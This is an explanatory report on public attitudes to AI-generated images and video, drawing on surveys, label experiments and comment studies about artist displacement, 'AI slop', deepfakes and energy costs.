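# Public Attitudes to Generative AI Images and Video: Displaced Artists, Content Flooding and Trust

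## Generated images and video, and how attitudes to them are measured

Generative AI is software that produces new images, video, sound or text from a user's description. Since 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to type a sentence and get a picture, and more recently a short film with speech and music. Many people distrust generated content, meaning material made wholly or mostly by such software, and they have three main worries. The first is displacement, where human creators lose sales, commissions or jobs because buyers use generated content instead. The second is content flooding, where generated content grows until other material becomes harder to find or earns less. The third is that realistic fakes will leave nobody sure what is real. Many people who hold these views still use the tools.

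### How the tools work and what they can do

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, attributes the field's progress to better algorithms, more computing power and the huge supply of such pairs on social media and the wider internet. Many current systems use a method called diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to each picture, and a neural network learns to predict and remove that noise, with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps until an image that fits the user's description remains. Most systems save computing by working on a compressed version of the picture, which a second network expands to full size. Video is harder because faces, objects and movement have to stay consistent between frames, and it takes far more computing power.

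The training pictures came from people, mostly without their permission. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that in many cases the makers of training data neither agreed to its use nor received payment or credit. A trained network does not work by cutting and pasting from stored pictures, although researchers have shown that AI systems sometimes closely reproduce parts of their training data.

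Opinion data on generated images and video should be read with their dates in mind, because the technology changed quickly. In 2022 DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion made image generation available to the public. OpenAI previewed Sora, a text-to-video model, in February 2024. Generated video with sound reached a mass audience the following year, when OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a model with synchronized dialogue and sound effects, along with a consumer app, on 30 September 2025. People surveyed in early 2023 were therefore judging still pictures, often with mangled hands, while those surveyed in 2026 were judging video with speech. OpenAI closed the Sora product in April 2026. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of a wider cull of projects that used too much server capacity, so it is not clear evidence that public disapproval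 had an effect.

Rival tools have since advanced. By November 2026, buyers expected built-in sound and standard clips ran for 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). MAGI-2, which the Chinese company Sand AI released that month, is typical of the leading tools. It makes up to 30 seconds of high-definition video with sound in one pass, cuts between camera shots, and accepts up to 20 reference pictures, clips and recordings. 杨 (2026), in *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布*, gives the price as 0.5 yuan a second, so a 30-second clip costs 15 yuan, or about two US dollars. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* (2026) lists still-image models that work at up to 8K resolution, combine ten or more reference pictures, edit a selected part of an image and render lettering well.

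General-purpose AI models can now also produce a video from start to finish. 深眸财经's *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes a test in which the video creator Nate Herk gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one open-ended instruction to make a YouTube video about its own launch. The model did the research, wrote the script, produced narration in a cloned voice, added a digital presenter and edited it all into a video ready to publish.

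Generated video still has visible faults. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a comparison of four Chinese video models, opens with complaints from working users that the lead character's face changes between shots, Chinese characters on shop signs come out as gibberish, and every failed attempt costs money. Viewers who spot such errors may overestimate how easy generated video is to recognise, since they cannot count the clips they failed to notice.

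### What people mean by "AI slop"

Low-effort generated content published in bulk is popularly called AI slop. Scientific American dates references to it back to at least 2022. The lexical researcher Garson O'Toole collected early examples for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, including one from a January 2024 Rolling Stone article (O'Toole, 2024, *Word*). The term took off that May, when a writer who posts as "deepfates" predicted that "slop" would become the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. The British programmer Simon Willison took up the idea within days. In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, Willison (2024) objects to bad manners. Willison uses AI tools happily, thinks that "not all AI-generated content is slop", and keeps the word for material "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it".

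Dictionaries define "slop" differently. According to Furman (2025), *Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025 is AI 'slop'*, the dictionary's definition is based on low quality and large quantity and does not mention whether anybody asked for the content. Some people use the word more broadly, for any generated image.

Scholars have not agreed on what counts as slop either. Kommers et al. (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that it has a sharp boundary and describe its typical features instead. Slop looks competent but has little substance or craft, takes a fraction of the effort that the same thing would need without AI, and can be produced for a mass audience. On this account, a photorealistic image can still be slop, as with "Shrimp Jesus", a widely shared image combining Jesus with shrimp. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib and colleagues interviewed experts in writing,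 philosophy and language technology, then had readers mark up passages. Yes-or-no judgements of whether a text was slop were partly subjective, but they correlated with qualities such as coherence and relevance. Most other academic work on slop is still conceptual, as *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) notes in its survey of definitions. Any count of slop therefore depends on who is counting, while a count of generated content needs only a reliable way to tell where a work came from, though that is also difficult.

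### Costs that fall on other people

Much of the case against generated content concerns externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who took no part in the choice that caused them. The economist Arthur Pigou analysed such costs in 1920, using factory smoke as one example. Neighbours breathe the smoke, but the price of the factory's goods doesn't reflect the harm to them.

Suppose, for example, that a video platform has 100,000 users and that each would gain 1 unit of satisfaction or income from posting a generated clip. Each clip also makes the platform slightly harder to search, which takes 0.00002 units from every user. Nobody would notice so small a loss, but across 100,000 users it adds up to 2 units, twice what the poster gains. If *n* people post one clip each, a poster ends up with 1 − 0.00002*n* units and a non-poster with −0.00002*n*.

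| Users who post | Search cost to every user | Result for a poster | Result for a non-poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | +0.99998 | −0.00002 |
| 25,000 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 100,000 | 2 | −1 | nobody left |

If everyone posts, each user is 1 unit worse off than if nobody did. But each user gains almost a full unit by posting, whatever the others do. So someone could sincerely want the clips gone and still have good reason to upload one.

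The conclusion depends on the numbers. If the search cost fell to 0.000005 units, a clip would cost 0.5 units in total against a gain of 1. The externality would remain, but everyone would be 0.5 units better off if everyone posted. Judging whether posting leaves people worse off therefore requires an estimate of the cost to bystanders. Pigou's remedy, a tax equal to the harm done to others, requires the same figure, and Faivre and Cen concede that such figures are often hard to obtain.

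The three worries do not fit the concept equally well. Extra searching is clearly an externality, and so is the work of checking whether a video is real, which Faivre and Cen say cheap content shifts onto users, platforms and public institutions. Displacement fits less well. An illustrator who loses a commission to a cheaper rival is worse off, but the buyer gains, and Faivre and Cen accept that replacing labour is not in itself an externality. They think the creative industries are a stronger case than most, because AI firms use creators' work without paying for it and then sell output that competes with it. Whether this argument is persuasive depends largely on what one thinks creators were owed.

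Perceived harm is also different from measured harm. If most people in a survey say that generated clips have made a platform worse, that is evidence of what they believe. Evidence about the platform itself would be something like how long users took to find a video they wanted before and after the clips arrived. Survey answers can overstate the harm, because people may blame AI for bad videos that humans made, or understate it, because people may not notice a harm that affects each of them only slightly. Perceived harm still matters a good deal, since it influences boycotts, votes and what companies think the public will tolerate.

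### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys supply most of the evidence on opinion. The best use a probability sample, which researchers draw at random from the population so that nearly everyone has a chance of being chosen. Random selection justifies a margin of error. If half of 1,000 randomly chosen adults dislike generated advertising, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way, meaning that about 95 of every 100 such samples would land within 3 points of the true share. Estimates for subgroups are less precise, and with 150 respondents under 30, the margin for that group grows to about 8 points. Comparisons over time are also less precise, so a rise from 50 to 53 percent between two polls of 1,000 could easily be chance. The margin covers only random variation between samples, not errors caused by slanted questions or by people refusing to answer.

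Opt-in panels are cheaper and very common. A company recruits volunteers, usually online and for small rewards, and weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population in age, education and other traits. Pollsters often report a margin of error for these panels too, but it is valid only if the weighting has removed every relevant difference between volunteers and everyone else. That is a strong assumption here, because people who fill in online questionnaires probably encounter AI tools more often than others do, and recruiting more volunteers does not remove that difference.

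Label experiments measure how knowing that AI was used changes people's judgement. Researchers show people the same work, randomly telling some that a human made it and others that AI did, and compare the ratings. Because the labels are random, a gap larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the label. A drop in ratings or trust caused by the AI label is called a disclosure penalty. Using opt-in volunteers is less of a problem in this design because the comparison is within the sample, although the penalty could still differ among people who never join panels.

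Studies use different rating scales, so researchers convert the gap into an effect size called *d*, which is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread). If a painting averages 4.6 out of 7 with the human label and 4.2 with the AI label, and the standard deviation is 1.6, then *d* is 0.4 / 1.6, or 0.25. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. With bell-shaped ratings, a *d* of 0.25 means that the average score under the human label is higher than about 60 percent of the scores under the AI label, compared with 50 percent if the label had no effect. A penalty of that size is real, but many people would still prefer the painting labeled as AI.

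Public rankings of video models, by contrast, ask voters to compare two clips without knowing which model made either. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) cautions that the resulting scores on one such site, Arena, reflect users' taste rather than absolute ability. The scores also come from comparisons between AI models, so a high score doesn't show whether anyone would choose a model's clips over human-made ones.

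Interviews and coded comments are better than surveys at finding the reasons for people's attitudes. Interviews let people raise worries that no questionnaire writer thought of. Researchers sort comments into categories, or codes, and ideally two people code the same material separately to see whether they agree. Neither method can measure how common a view is, because people who comment on a video are those who felt strongly enough to do so, and twenty illustrators who agree to an interview about AI are unlikely to be typical.

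Market data, such as sales, job advertisements, prices and streams, record what people and firms did. They are the natural way to test for displacement, but cause is hard to establish from them. If commissions fall after an image generator appears, the generator might be the reason, or advertisers might have been cutting budgets that year. The better studies compare work that AI can do with similar work that it cannot, and test whether the first fell further. Even then, the comparison works only if both kinds of work would have followed the same trend without AI.

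### Opinion of AI, opinion of a use, and behaviour

A good deal of confusion comes from treating three things as one: concern about AI in general, acceptance of a particular use, and personal use. A person may be worried about AI in general, have no objection to a small charity using a generated picture on a leaflet, and have made a dozen images for fun last month. The answer to a question about one of these is a poor guide to the others.

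Research on public attitudes has tended to ask about AI in general. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025. Nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, 12 percent on survey experiments and 8 percent on interviews. The largest group, 99 studies, asked about AI without specifying any kind or use. Sixteen dealt with generative AI and eight with art and design. Attitudes varied widely with the application. People tended to be more positive about AI that assists human experts, as in medical diagnosis, and less positive where it seemed to replace human judgement or threaten rights. An answer about "AI" therefore reflects whichever uses the respondent had in mind, which in 2026 could be anything from reading cancer scans to generating images for social media.

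Biały and colleagues also complain that researchers use perception, attitude, opinion and acceptance almost interchangeably. They define acceptance as willingness to use AI, which is the closest of the four to behaviour but is still a statement of intent. Someone who tells a pollster that they would never buy a book with a generated cover may later buy one because they didn't look closely or had no way of knowing.

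## What surveys find the public thinks

Americans have grown more wary of AI since 2021, and nearly all of the change happened in one short period. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, regularly asks US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021, 37 percent were more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) puts the figure at 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026. Pew recruits a probability sample of respondents by randomly selecting home addresses.

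| Survey date | More concerned than excited (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited than concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The 14-point jump came in the months after ChatGPT's launch, when image generators were also new to most people. The obvious explanation is that generative AI had reached a mass audience, although the surveys cannot separate people's own experience of the tools from the press coverage. A change in wording does not explain the jump, because the 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same words. Only the 2021 question began with a sentence about programs that learn to do human tasks (Pew Research Center, 2026), and the 2021 and 2022 results are a point apart.

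The share of US adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely moved since 2023. The June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. It put the share at 52 percent, up from 50 percent the year before, but the rise could be chance because the margin on that comparison is about 2.4 points. Among adults under 30, however, the share rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 percent. Both shifts look too large to be chance, even with the wider margins on age groups. The share of adults who think AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026.

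Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February about the effect they expected AI to have on society over the next 20 years. Sixteen percent expected a positive effect and 40 percent a negative one, while 31 percent expected equal parts good and bad and most of the rest were unsure. They were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 23 percent expecting a positive effect and 31 percent a negative one.

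YouGov (2026), a polling company whose respondents come from an opt-in panel, asked 1,099 US citizens a similar question five weeks later. It found that 31 percent expected a positive effect on society, nearly double Pew's figure, and 46 percent a negative one. Much of the difference probably comes from the middle option. People who expected both large benefits and large harms could say so in Pew's survey, but YouGov's nearest answer was "neither positive nor negative", which fits that view poorly, so some of them presumably picked a side. The volunteers on the panel may also be friendlier to AI than other people. YouGov's respondents were also more hopeful about their own lives than about society, with 31 percent expecting a positive effect on themselves and 28 percent a negative one. This is consistent with people thinking that the harms of AI fall mainly on others, but it is weak evidence,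 because people often rate their own prospects above their country's on subjects unrelated to technology.

Few people seem to be thinking of images when they answer such questions. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked the February respondents what type of AI first came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent robots or science fiction, and 7 percent images and videos. Measuring opinion on generated images therefore requires separate questions.

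### Opinion depends on the use

In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults to imagine learning that AI had done or helped with a task that people normally do. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* covers seven such situations, and in each one more people said they would react badly than well.

| What the person learns | Would feel more negative (%) | View would not change (%) |
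|---|---|---|
| AI helped write a candidate's speech they liked | 71 | 25 |
| AI will decide whether they get a loan | 57 | 35 |
| AI wrote a news article they found informative | 56 | 36 |
| AI made a painting they liked | 49 | 48 |
| AI recommended a doctor's promising treatment | 45 | 41 |
| A customer service agent was a chatbot | 41 | 53 |
| AI created a song they liked | 38 | 58 |

The painting question begins "Imagine you see a painting you really like." Since respondents already like the picture, the 49 percent who would like it less object to where it came from, not how it looks. The 48 percent whose view would not change are harder to interpret. Someone could believe that image generators are ruining illustrators' profession and still answer truthfully that they would like the painting just as much. The question measures whether AI would spoil a person's enjoyment, not whether that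 person approves of the tools.

Many people who would like the painting just as much if AI had made it still want to know who made it. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76 percent of adults in the same survey said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. Since 48 percent said they would like the painting just as much, at least 24 percent must hold both views.

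All seven answers are predictions, and people may misjudge how they would react, especially if one answer seems more respectable. The differences between situations are probably more reliable than the exact percentages, because the same people answered in the same format. Judging by those differences, learning that AI was involved does less damage to art than to politics or news, and less to a song than to a painting. This may be because audiences rely on speeches and news articles for things such as an honest account of events or of what a candidate thinks, and rely on paintings and songs for much less. The questions did not ask people for their reasons, so this is only an interpretation.

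Opinion also varies within a single art form. When YouGov asked about film in April 2026, 22 percent of respondents said it was unacceptable to use AI for visual effects, while 71 percent said the same about using it to replace all the actors. That 49-point gap is wider than the gap between any two of Pew's situations. Computers have produced film effects for decades, so using AI for them may seem like more of the same, whereas replacing the actors removes the people audiences come to see.

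Beliefs about quality do not closely match these objections. In spring 2026 YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 abilities. Each respondent rated a random 15, so about 750 people rated each ability. For visual art, 43 percent thought AI was worse than professionals, 19 percent about equal and 22 percent better. Opinion of its other creative work was lower, with 51 percent rating it worse at writing novels and 46 percent at composing music. People rated AI highest at translation, where only 19 percent thought it was worse. Americans thus rated AI higher at visual art than at music, yet Pew's respondents were more likely to turn against a generated painting than a generated song. The two surveys had different respondents, so nobody can match the answers person by person, but a low opinion of the results clearly does not fully explain the dislike of generated pictures.

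When asked simply which they prefer, people choose human work by a wide margin. Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI*, published around late summer 2025, found that about three in four Americans wanted humans to create news and entertainment, and two in three wanted humans to make marketing and art. Ipsos, a market research company, had tracked the question for a couple of years and saw little change even as generated content spread, which agrees with Pew's flat national trend since 2023. The two-in-three figure for art is higher than Pew's 49 percent, but the two results are compatible, because someone can prefer human art in principle and still enjoy a generated picture. Stating a preference is easy, and Ipsos did not ask how much money or convenience people would give up for human work.

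### Why young adults dislike generated art most

Opinion on AI-generated art differs more by age than by anything else Pew reports. In its June 2025 survey, two-thirds of adults under 30 said they would like a painting less if they learned that AI made it, compared with 36 percent of those aged 65 and over. The gap for a song was nearly as wide. This is surprising, since young adults use AI more than older adults do. The age pattern for AI in general was the reverse in the same survey, with under-30s less likely than people over 65 to feel more concerned than excited.

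| Pew question | Under 30 (%) | 65 and over (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Would like a painting less if AI made it, June 2025 | 66 | 36 |
| Would like a song less if AI made it, June 2025 | 53 | 26 |
| More concerned than excited about AI, June 2025 | 47 | 56 |
| More concerned than excited about AI, June 2026 | 55 | 59 |
| Has heard or read a lot about AI, June 2025 | 62 | 32 |
| AI will make people worse at thinking creatively, June 2025 | 61 | about 40 |
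| AI will lead to fewer US jobs, August 2024 | 61 | 58 |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs, June 2026 | 73 | 63 |

General anxiety about AI therefore can't explain why young people dislike AI-generated art. Their dislike must have something to do with art in particular, and there are several possible reasons.

One possible explanation is exposure, since people who see more generated images may get sick of them. Young adults hear much more about AI, and the share who have heard a lot rose by 29 points between 2022 and 2025, compared with 13 points among people over 65. But other comparisons count against this explanation. Among Asian Americans, 65 percent had heard a lot about AI and 49 percent would like the painting less, while among White Americans the figures were 45 and 54 percent. Nationally, the share who had heard a lot rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 48 percent in 2026, but the share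 more concerned than excited was 52 percent in both years. Hearing about AI is also a crude measure of exposure to generated pictures. A survey that asked how often people notice such pictures in their feeds would be a better test.

A second possible explanation is the value that young people place on creativity. Kennedy and colleagues found that 61 percent of under-30s think AI will make people worse at thinking creatively, about 20 points more than among people over 65. Some of this may come from experience. Among chatbot users of all ages, 43 percent say the tools help their own creativity and 22 percent say they hurt it, but according to McClain and Park, users under 30 are as likely to report harm as help. This explanation fits best of those with survey evidence, because it concerns art and the age gap is large. But it may only restate the puzzle, since a person who dislikes generated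 paintings will probably also tell a pollster that AI is bad for creativity, and neither view need cause the other.

Young people's fears for their own careers are unlikely to explain the 30-point gap over paintings, although newspapers tend to offer that explanation because people in their twenties are just starting work. In August 2024, ten months before Pew asked about the painting, under-30s were only 3 points more likely than people over 65 to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and less likely than people aged 30 to 64. Job fears better explain the recent rise in general concern among the young, because the two grew together. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points and the share more concerned than excited about AI rose by 16.

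Social influence is a fourth possibility. Young adults spend a lot of time on platforms where illustrators complain about image generators and users mock people for posting slop, and they may have picked up their disapproval there. This is plausible, but none of these surveys measured it.

It is also unclear whether the pattern reflects age or generation. About five of the twelve birth years in the 2026 under-30 group have come of age since 2021, but these newcomers cannot account for the whole rise in general concern from 31 to 55 percent. If everyone else had stayed at 31 percent, almost 90 percent of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited, which is hard to believe. Some young adults must have changed their minds. The same calculation isn't possible for the painting and song questions, because Pew has published only one round of them, and no one knows whether today's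 25-year-olds will be more accepting of generated art by 50.

Responses also differ by race and ethnicity. In the June 2025 survey, 54 percent of White adults said they would like the painting less, compared with 49 percent of Asian adults, 40 percent of Hispanic adults and 34 percent of Black adults. Pew Research Center found a similar order for news articles. White Americans are older on average, and older people mind generated paintings less, so age cannot explain the higher figure for White adults. The Asian figures cover only English speakers, so they may not hold for recent immigrants.

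### Differences between countries

People in most other countries are less concerned about AI than Americans are. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. The median shares across these countries were 34 percent more concerned than excited, 42 percent equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent more excited than concerned. Around half of adults were more concerned than excited in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, and "more excited" was not the most common answer in any country. Older people, women, people with less education and people who use the internet less were particularly likely to be concerned.

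Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, which uses Pew's figures, finds that richer countries tend to be more pessimistic about AI and that English-speaking countries are among the most sceptical. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* draws the same conclusion about English-speaking countries from separate polls. Income does not explain everything, since South Korea and Israel are rich but among the least worried countries in Pew's data, alongside India and Nigeria, while Brazil is much poorer than Australia but about as concerned.

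Two surveys published within a week of each other in September 2026, each covering 37 countries, seemed to disagree. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports Pew's findings of pessimism about jobs and economic inequality and growing concern about AI in some places, with concern especially widespread in high-income countries. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports more positive results. In 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

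Both findings can be right, because a person may be hopeful about AI on the whole and still expect it to destroy more jobs than it creates. Pew's concerned-or-excited question also includes an option for people with mixed feelings. The polls agree on which countries worry most, since Gallup too found high levels of worry in the West. Domestic polls alone would therefore give an American a misleading idea of world opinion, and Gallup's headline would mislead anyone who took it as a description of the United States.

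Brazil shows how far such comparisons can mislead. In Pew's 2025 survey, it was one of the five countries where about half of adults were more concerned than excited. A June 2026 poll by the research company Public First, covered by GZERO Media (2026), found Brazil, Nigeria, Vietnam and India among the countries most confident that AI would have a positive effect on society, and the United States and Canada the most negative. Opinion in Brazil may have changed in a year, but a swing that large seems unlikely. The polls asked different questions, one about feelings and the other about effects, and their samples may also differ. Since people who use the internet less are more likely to be concerned, any poll that misses them will make a country look more optimistic than it is, especially where many people are offline. Differences in optimism between countries can therefore partly reflect how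 well each poll reached poor and old people.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) leaves the United States out of some analyses because Pew could not directly compare its two American samples. If two samples from one country can't always be compared, even when the same organisation collects them, readers should be cautious about a gap of a few points between two countries.

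The best evidence on how attitudes to AI differ between countries comes from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions around the world. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) compares about 42,000 adults in 29 countries on whether AI will take over many jobs, whether they would ride in a driverless car and whether they would let a robot operate on them. About 60 percent were worried about jobs, ranging from 43 percent in Finland to 82 percent in the Philippines, with the United States at 68 percent. Countries ranked differently depending on the use of AI. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to average on robotic surgery, while people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than others with both the cars and the surgery. The questions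 did not cover images or video.

Bautista and colleagues also found that only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in answers lies between countries, with the rest between individuals in the same country. National averages can still differ visibly. If 60 percent of people are worried in the average country and 6 percent of the variation lies between countries, about two-thirds of countries should fall between 49 and 70 percent. But two people from the same country can easily differ more than two national averages do, and nationality is a poor predictor of what a person thinks.

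The interview dates also limit the comparison. The institutes collected their data between late 2022 and early 2026, and concern in the United States rose by 14 points in less than eight months of that period. If opinion elsewhere moved as fast, a country surveyed in late 2022 would look calmer than one surveyed a year later, even if there were no real difference between them.

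## The costs to society that people name in their own words

Pew also let respondents to its June 2025 survey explain their views of AI in their own words. Kennedy and colleagues report that 57 percent of US adults rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25 percent rated its benefits as high. Among those who saw high risks, 27 percent wrote about the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18 percent about inaccurate information and 9 percent about lost jobs (New Space Economy, 2025). These answers concern AI in general, and people who discuss image and video generators worry far more about artists.

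### Early opinion, 2022 to 2024

*Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 35 visitors to a public science event at a Finnish university in 2022, who received fliers there and filled in the questionnaire at home. Most were students, 12 had tried an image generator and 10 considered themselves artists. Many could think of no danger to themselves, but they named plenty for society. The most common concern was faked pictures that manipulate opinion, and another common one was that companies would stop commissioning artists. Respondents also objected that developers had trained the tools on artists' work without consent, that anyone could now imitate a living artist's style, and that generated pictures would all look alike.

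Most of the 35 respondents had little idea how the tools worked. Thirteen thought the software fetched pictures from a search engine or database, and 11 thought it mixed existing ones together. Both beliefs are wrong, but the complaint about consent still holds, because developers did copy the pictures to train on them. Respondents also tended to focus on one danger, so the study shows which worries came to mind first, not how many people would have agreed with each.

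In *Sora OpenAI's Prelude*, Hadi Mogavi, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,347 comments about Sora from early 2024, before the public could use it. The comments came from two Reddit forums, one about OpenAI and one for users of the 3D graphics program Blender. One researcher made a first pass through them to find themes, and the paper does not report how often each theme came up. Commenters expected much cheaper advertising, games and teaching videos. They also feared for creative jobs and worried about disinformation and bias, and one complained that the software gave most Indians European features. A high-school student who planned to study 3D modelling was "absolutely terrified" that the education would soon be worthless.

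In *Sora is Incredible and Scary*, Zhou, Choudhry and colleagues (2024) analysed 292 comments under four popular posts on X. Two showed Sora's videos, one compared them with Midjourney's pictures, and one came from an artist who said Midjourney had copied her work. Commenters worried most about film and other creative industries. They also accused OpenAI of putting profit before safety, expected fake videos to turn up in courts and elections, and asked whether the videos were worth the electricity.

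The way Zhou and colleagues chose comments probably made opinion look more hostile than it was. The four posts drew about 11,000 comments in total, and the researchers left out short ones such as "this is great", which must have removed a lot of simple praise. An artist's complaint about copying was also bound to attract comments about copying.

### What later studies confirm and change

Even people who enjoy generated video still worry about deception. In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) examined 254 comments under 41 videos in the Sora app. Some users admitted to briefly mistaking a clip for real footage. Others predicted that relatives and Facebook users would be fooled, and some suspected that their fellow commenters were bots. Users also complained about theft, but they accused one another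 of stealing prompts, the typed descriptions that produce a video. They defended prompts as their own creative work, although the app's model had learned from other people's work.

The main change is that people now complain about the volume of AI content. In the 2024 comments, AI content farms were mostly a prediction. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* draws on 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop", written between January 2023 and October 2025. Of these, 305 criticised the content itself, for faults such as merged bodies, cruelty to animals and plots that made no sense. Platforms and their algorithms were blamed in 110, and some users said they had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times without effect. Wider harms to society, such as lost jobs or environmental damage, came up in 25, while 68 expressed enjoyment. People who write "AI slop" are usually reacting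 to something in front of them, so the count of 25 probably understates how many people share those wider concerns.

The best evidence on how people weigh these costs against each other comes from Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 20 users of Mastodon and Bluesky, two social networks that spread control among many parties. They asked about seven possible uses of generative AI, including shortening a post, summarising a feed and making a picture to go with a post. The interviewees raised most of the costs that people had named by 2024, but they judged some uses more favourably than others.

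The interviewees disagreed about the picture. One avoided generating art altogether because of the effect on artists. Another doubted that the picture was necessary but would accept it if the poster disclosed the use of AI. A third wanted a good reason for it because of the energy they believed it consumed. Some were surprised by their own views, including one who started from "AI bad!" but found several uses worthwhile. These 20 people are not typical of the public. Many users of such networks chose them to get away from large companies, so the interviewees probably care more than most people about who owns AI.

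### Who bears each cost

Six costs recur in these studies, and only some of them are externalities.

| Cost people name | Who bears it | What the user pays | Kind of complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost work for artists | Illustrators, designers and art students | Nothing, and usually saves money | Loss through competition, which many think unfair |
| Use of work without consent | People whose work trained the models | Usually nothing | Violation of consent, and an externality if licence income is lost |
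| Volume of poor content | Everyone who searches or scrolls | A tiny share | Externality |
| Deception | People who are fooled, and honest people whom others disbelieve | Little, unless caught | Externality, and often a deliberate wrong |
| Energy and water use | Neighbours of data centres, and everyone through the climate | At most a share of the electricity bill | Externality |
| Wealth gathered by a few firms | People with less money and influence | Subscriptions, which add to it | Unfair distribution of money and power |

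Even people who like AI worry about lost work. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, used its software to interview 1,250 professionals, who were optimistic about most topics but pessimistic about the displacement of artists. Suppose an illustrator would have drawn a book cover for $300, and could otherwise have used those hours for something worth $200 to them. If the publisher instead generates an equally good cover for $10, it saves $290 and the illustrator loses $100, so together they are $190 better off. If the illustrator can do nothing of value with the freed hours, they lose the full $300, and together the two are $10 worse off. Economists call a loss that reaches people through prices a pecuniary externality. They don't usually treat it as a reason for a tax, because the buyer's gain offsets much or all of it. The illustrator may still have been treated unfairly. Market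 data would be needed to show whether artists have lost sales.

The complaint about consent is partly about money. If artists would otherwise have sold licences, their lost income is an externality, a cost to people outside the transaction. But people object even when no money is at stake. One artist interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) thought that asking for consent would make generative AI "a lot more ethical", yet still worried that the models would produce images that demean other people. Commenters on X disagreed about whether using artists' work this way was wrong at all. Some said every artist learns from other people's pictures, and others replied that this confuses human learning with using material that requires a licence. They also argued about whether artists had already consented by accepting the terms of the sites where they posted.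 These questions get little space in published debate. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) maps 125 news articles, podcasts, academic papers and other documents on AI art, and assigns 38 percent of the material to the philosophy of creativity but only 7.5 percent to governance and rights.

The volume of generated content is the clearest externality of the six. The Reddit users who blame platforms have a point, because a clip that no feed recommends does viewers almost no harm. Platforms earn money from the attention that recommended clips attract, so they too gain while others bear the harm. How much generated content platforms carry has to be measured.

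Deception harms honest people as well as those it fools. One Reddit user said their parents had abandoned prescribed treatment after watching AI-generated advertisements. An artist in the Finnish study feared that artists would constantly have to prove their work was their own. In both that study and the Sora comments, people tended to see deception as a danger to others rather than to themselves. Communication researchers call this the third-person effect. It is a reason for caution, because people may overestimate how gullible others are or underestimate their own chances of being fooled.

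Energy use is an externality, like Pigou's factory smoke. A commenter on X asked how much carbon a single Sora clip had released, and a Reddit user complained about "wasting several gallons of water to trick a bunch of grandmas". Subscribers presumably pay some of the company's electricity bill, but the price leaves out most of the harm from pollution, and people who use free tools don't pay even for the electricity. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes data centres that burn gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection, a practice that has led to local protests over pollution.

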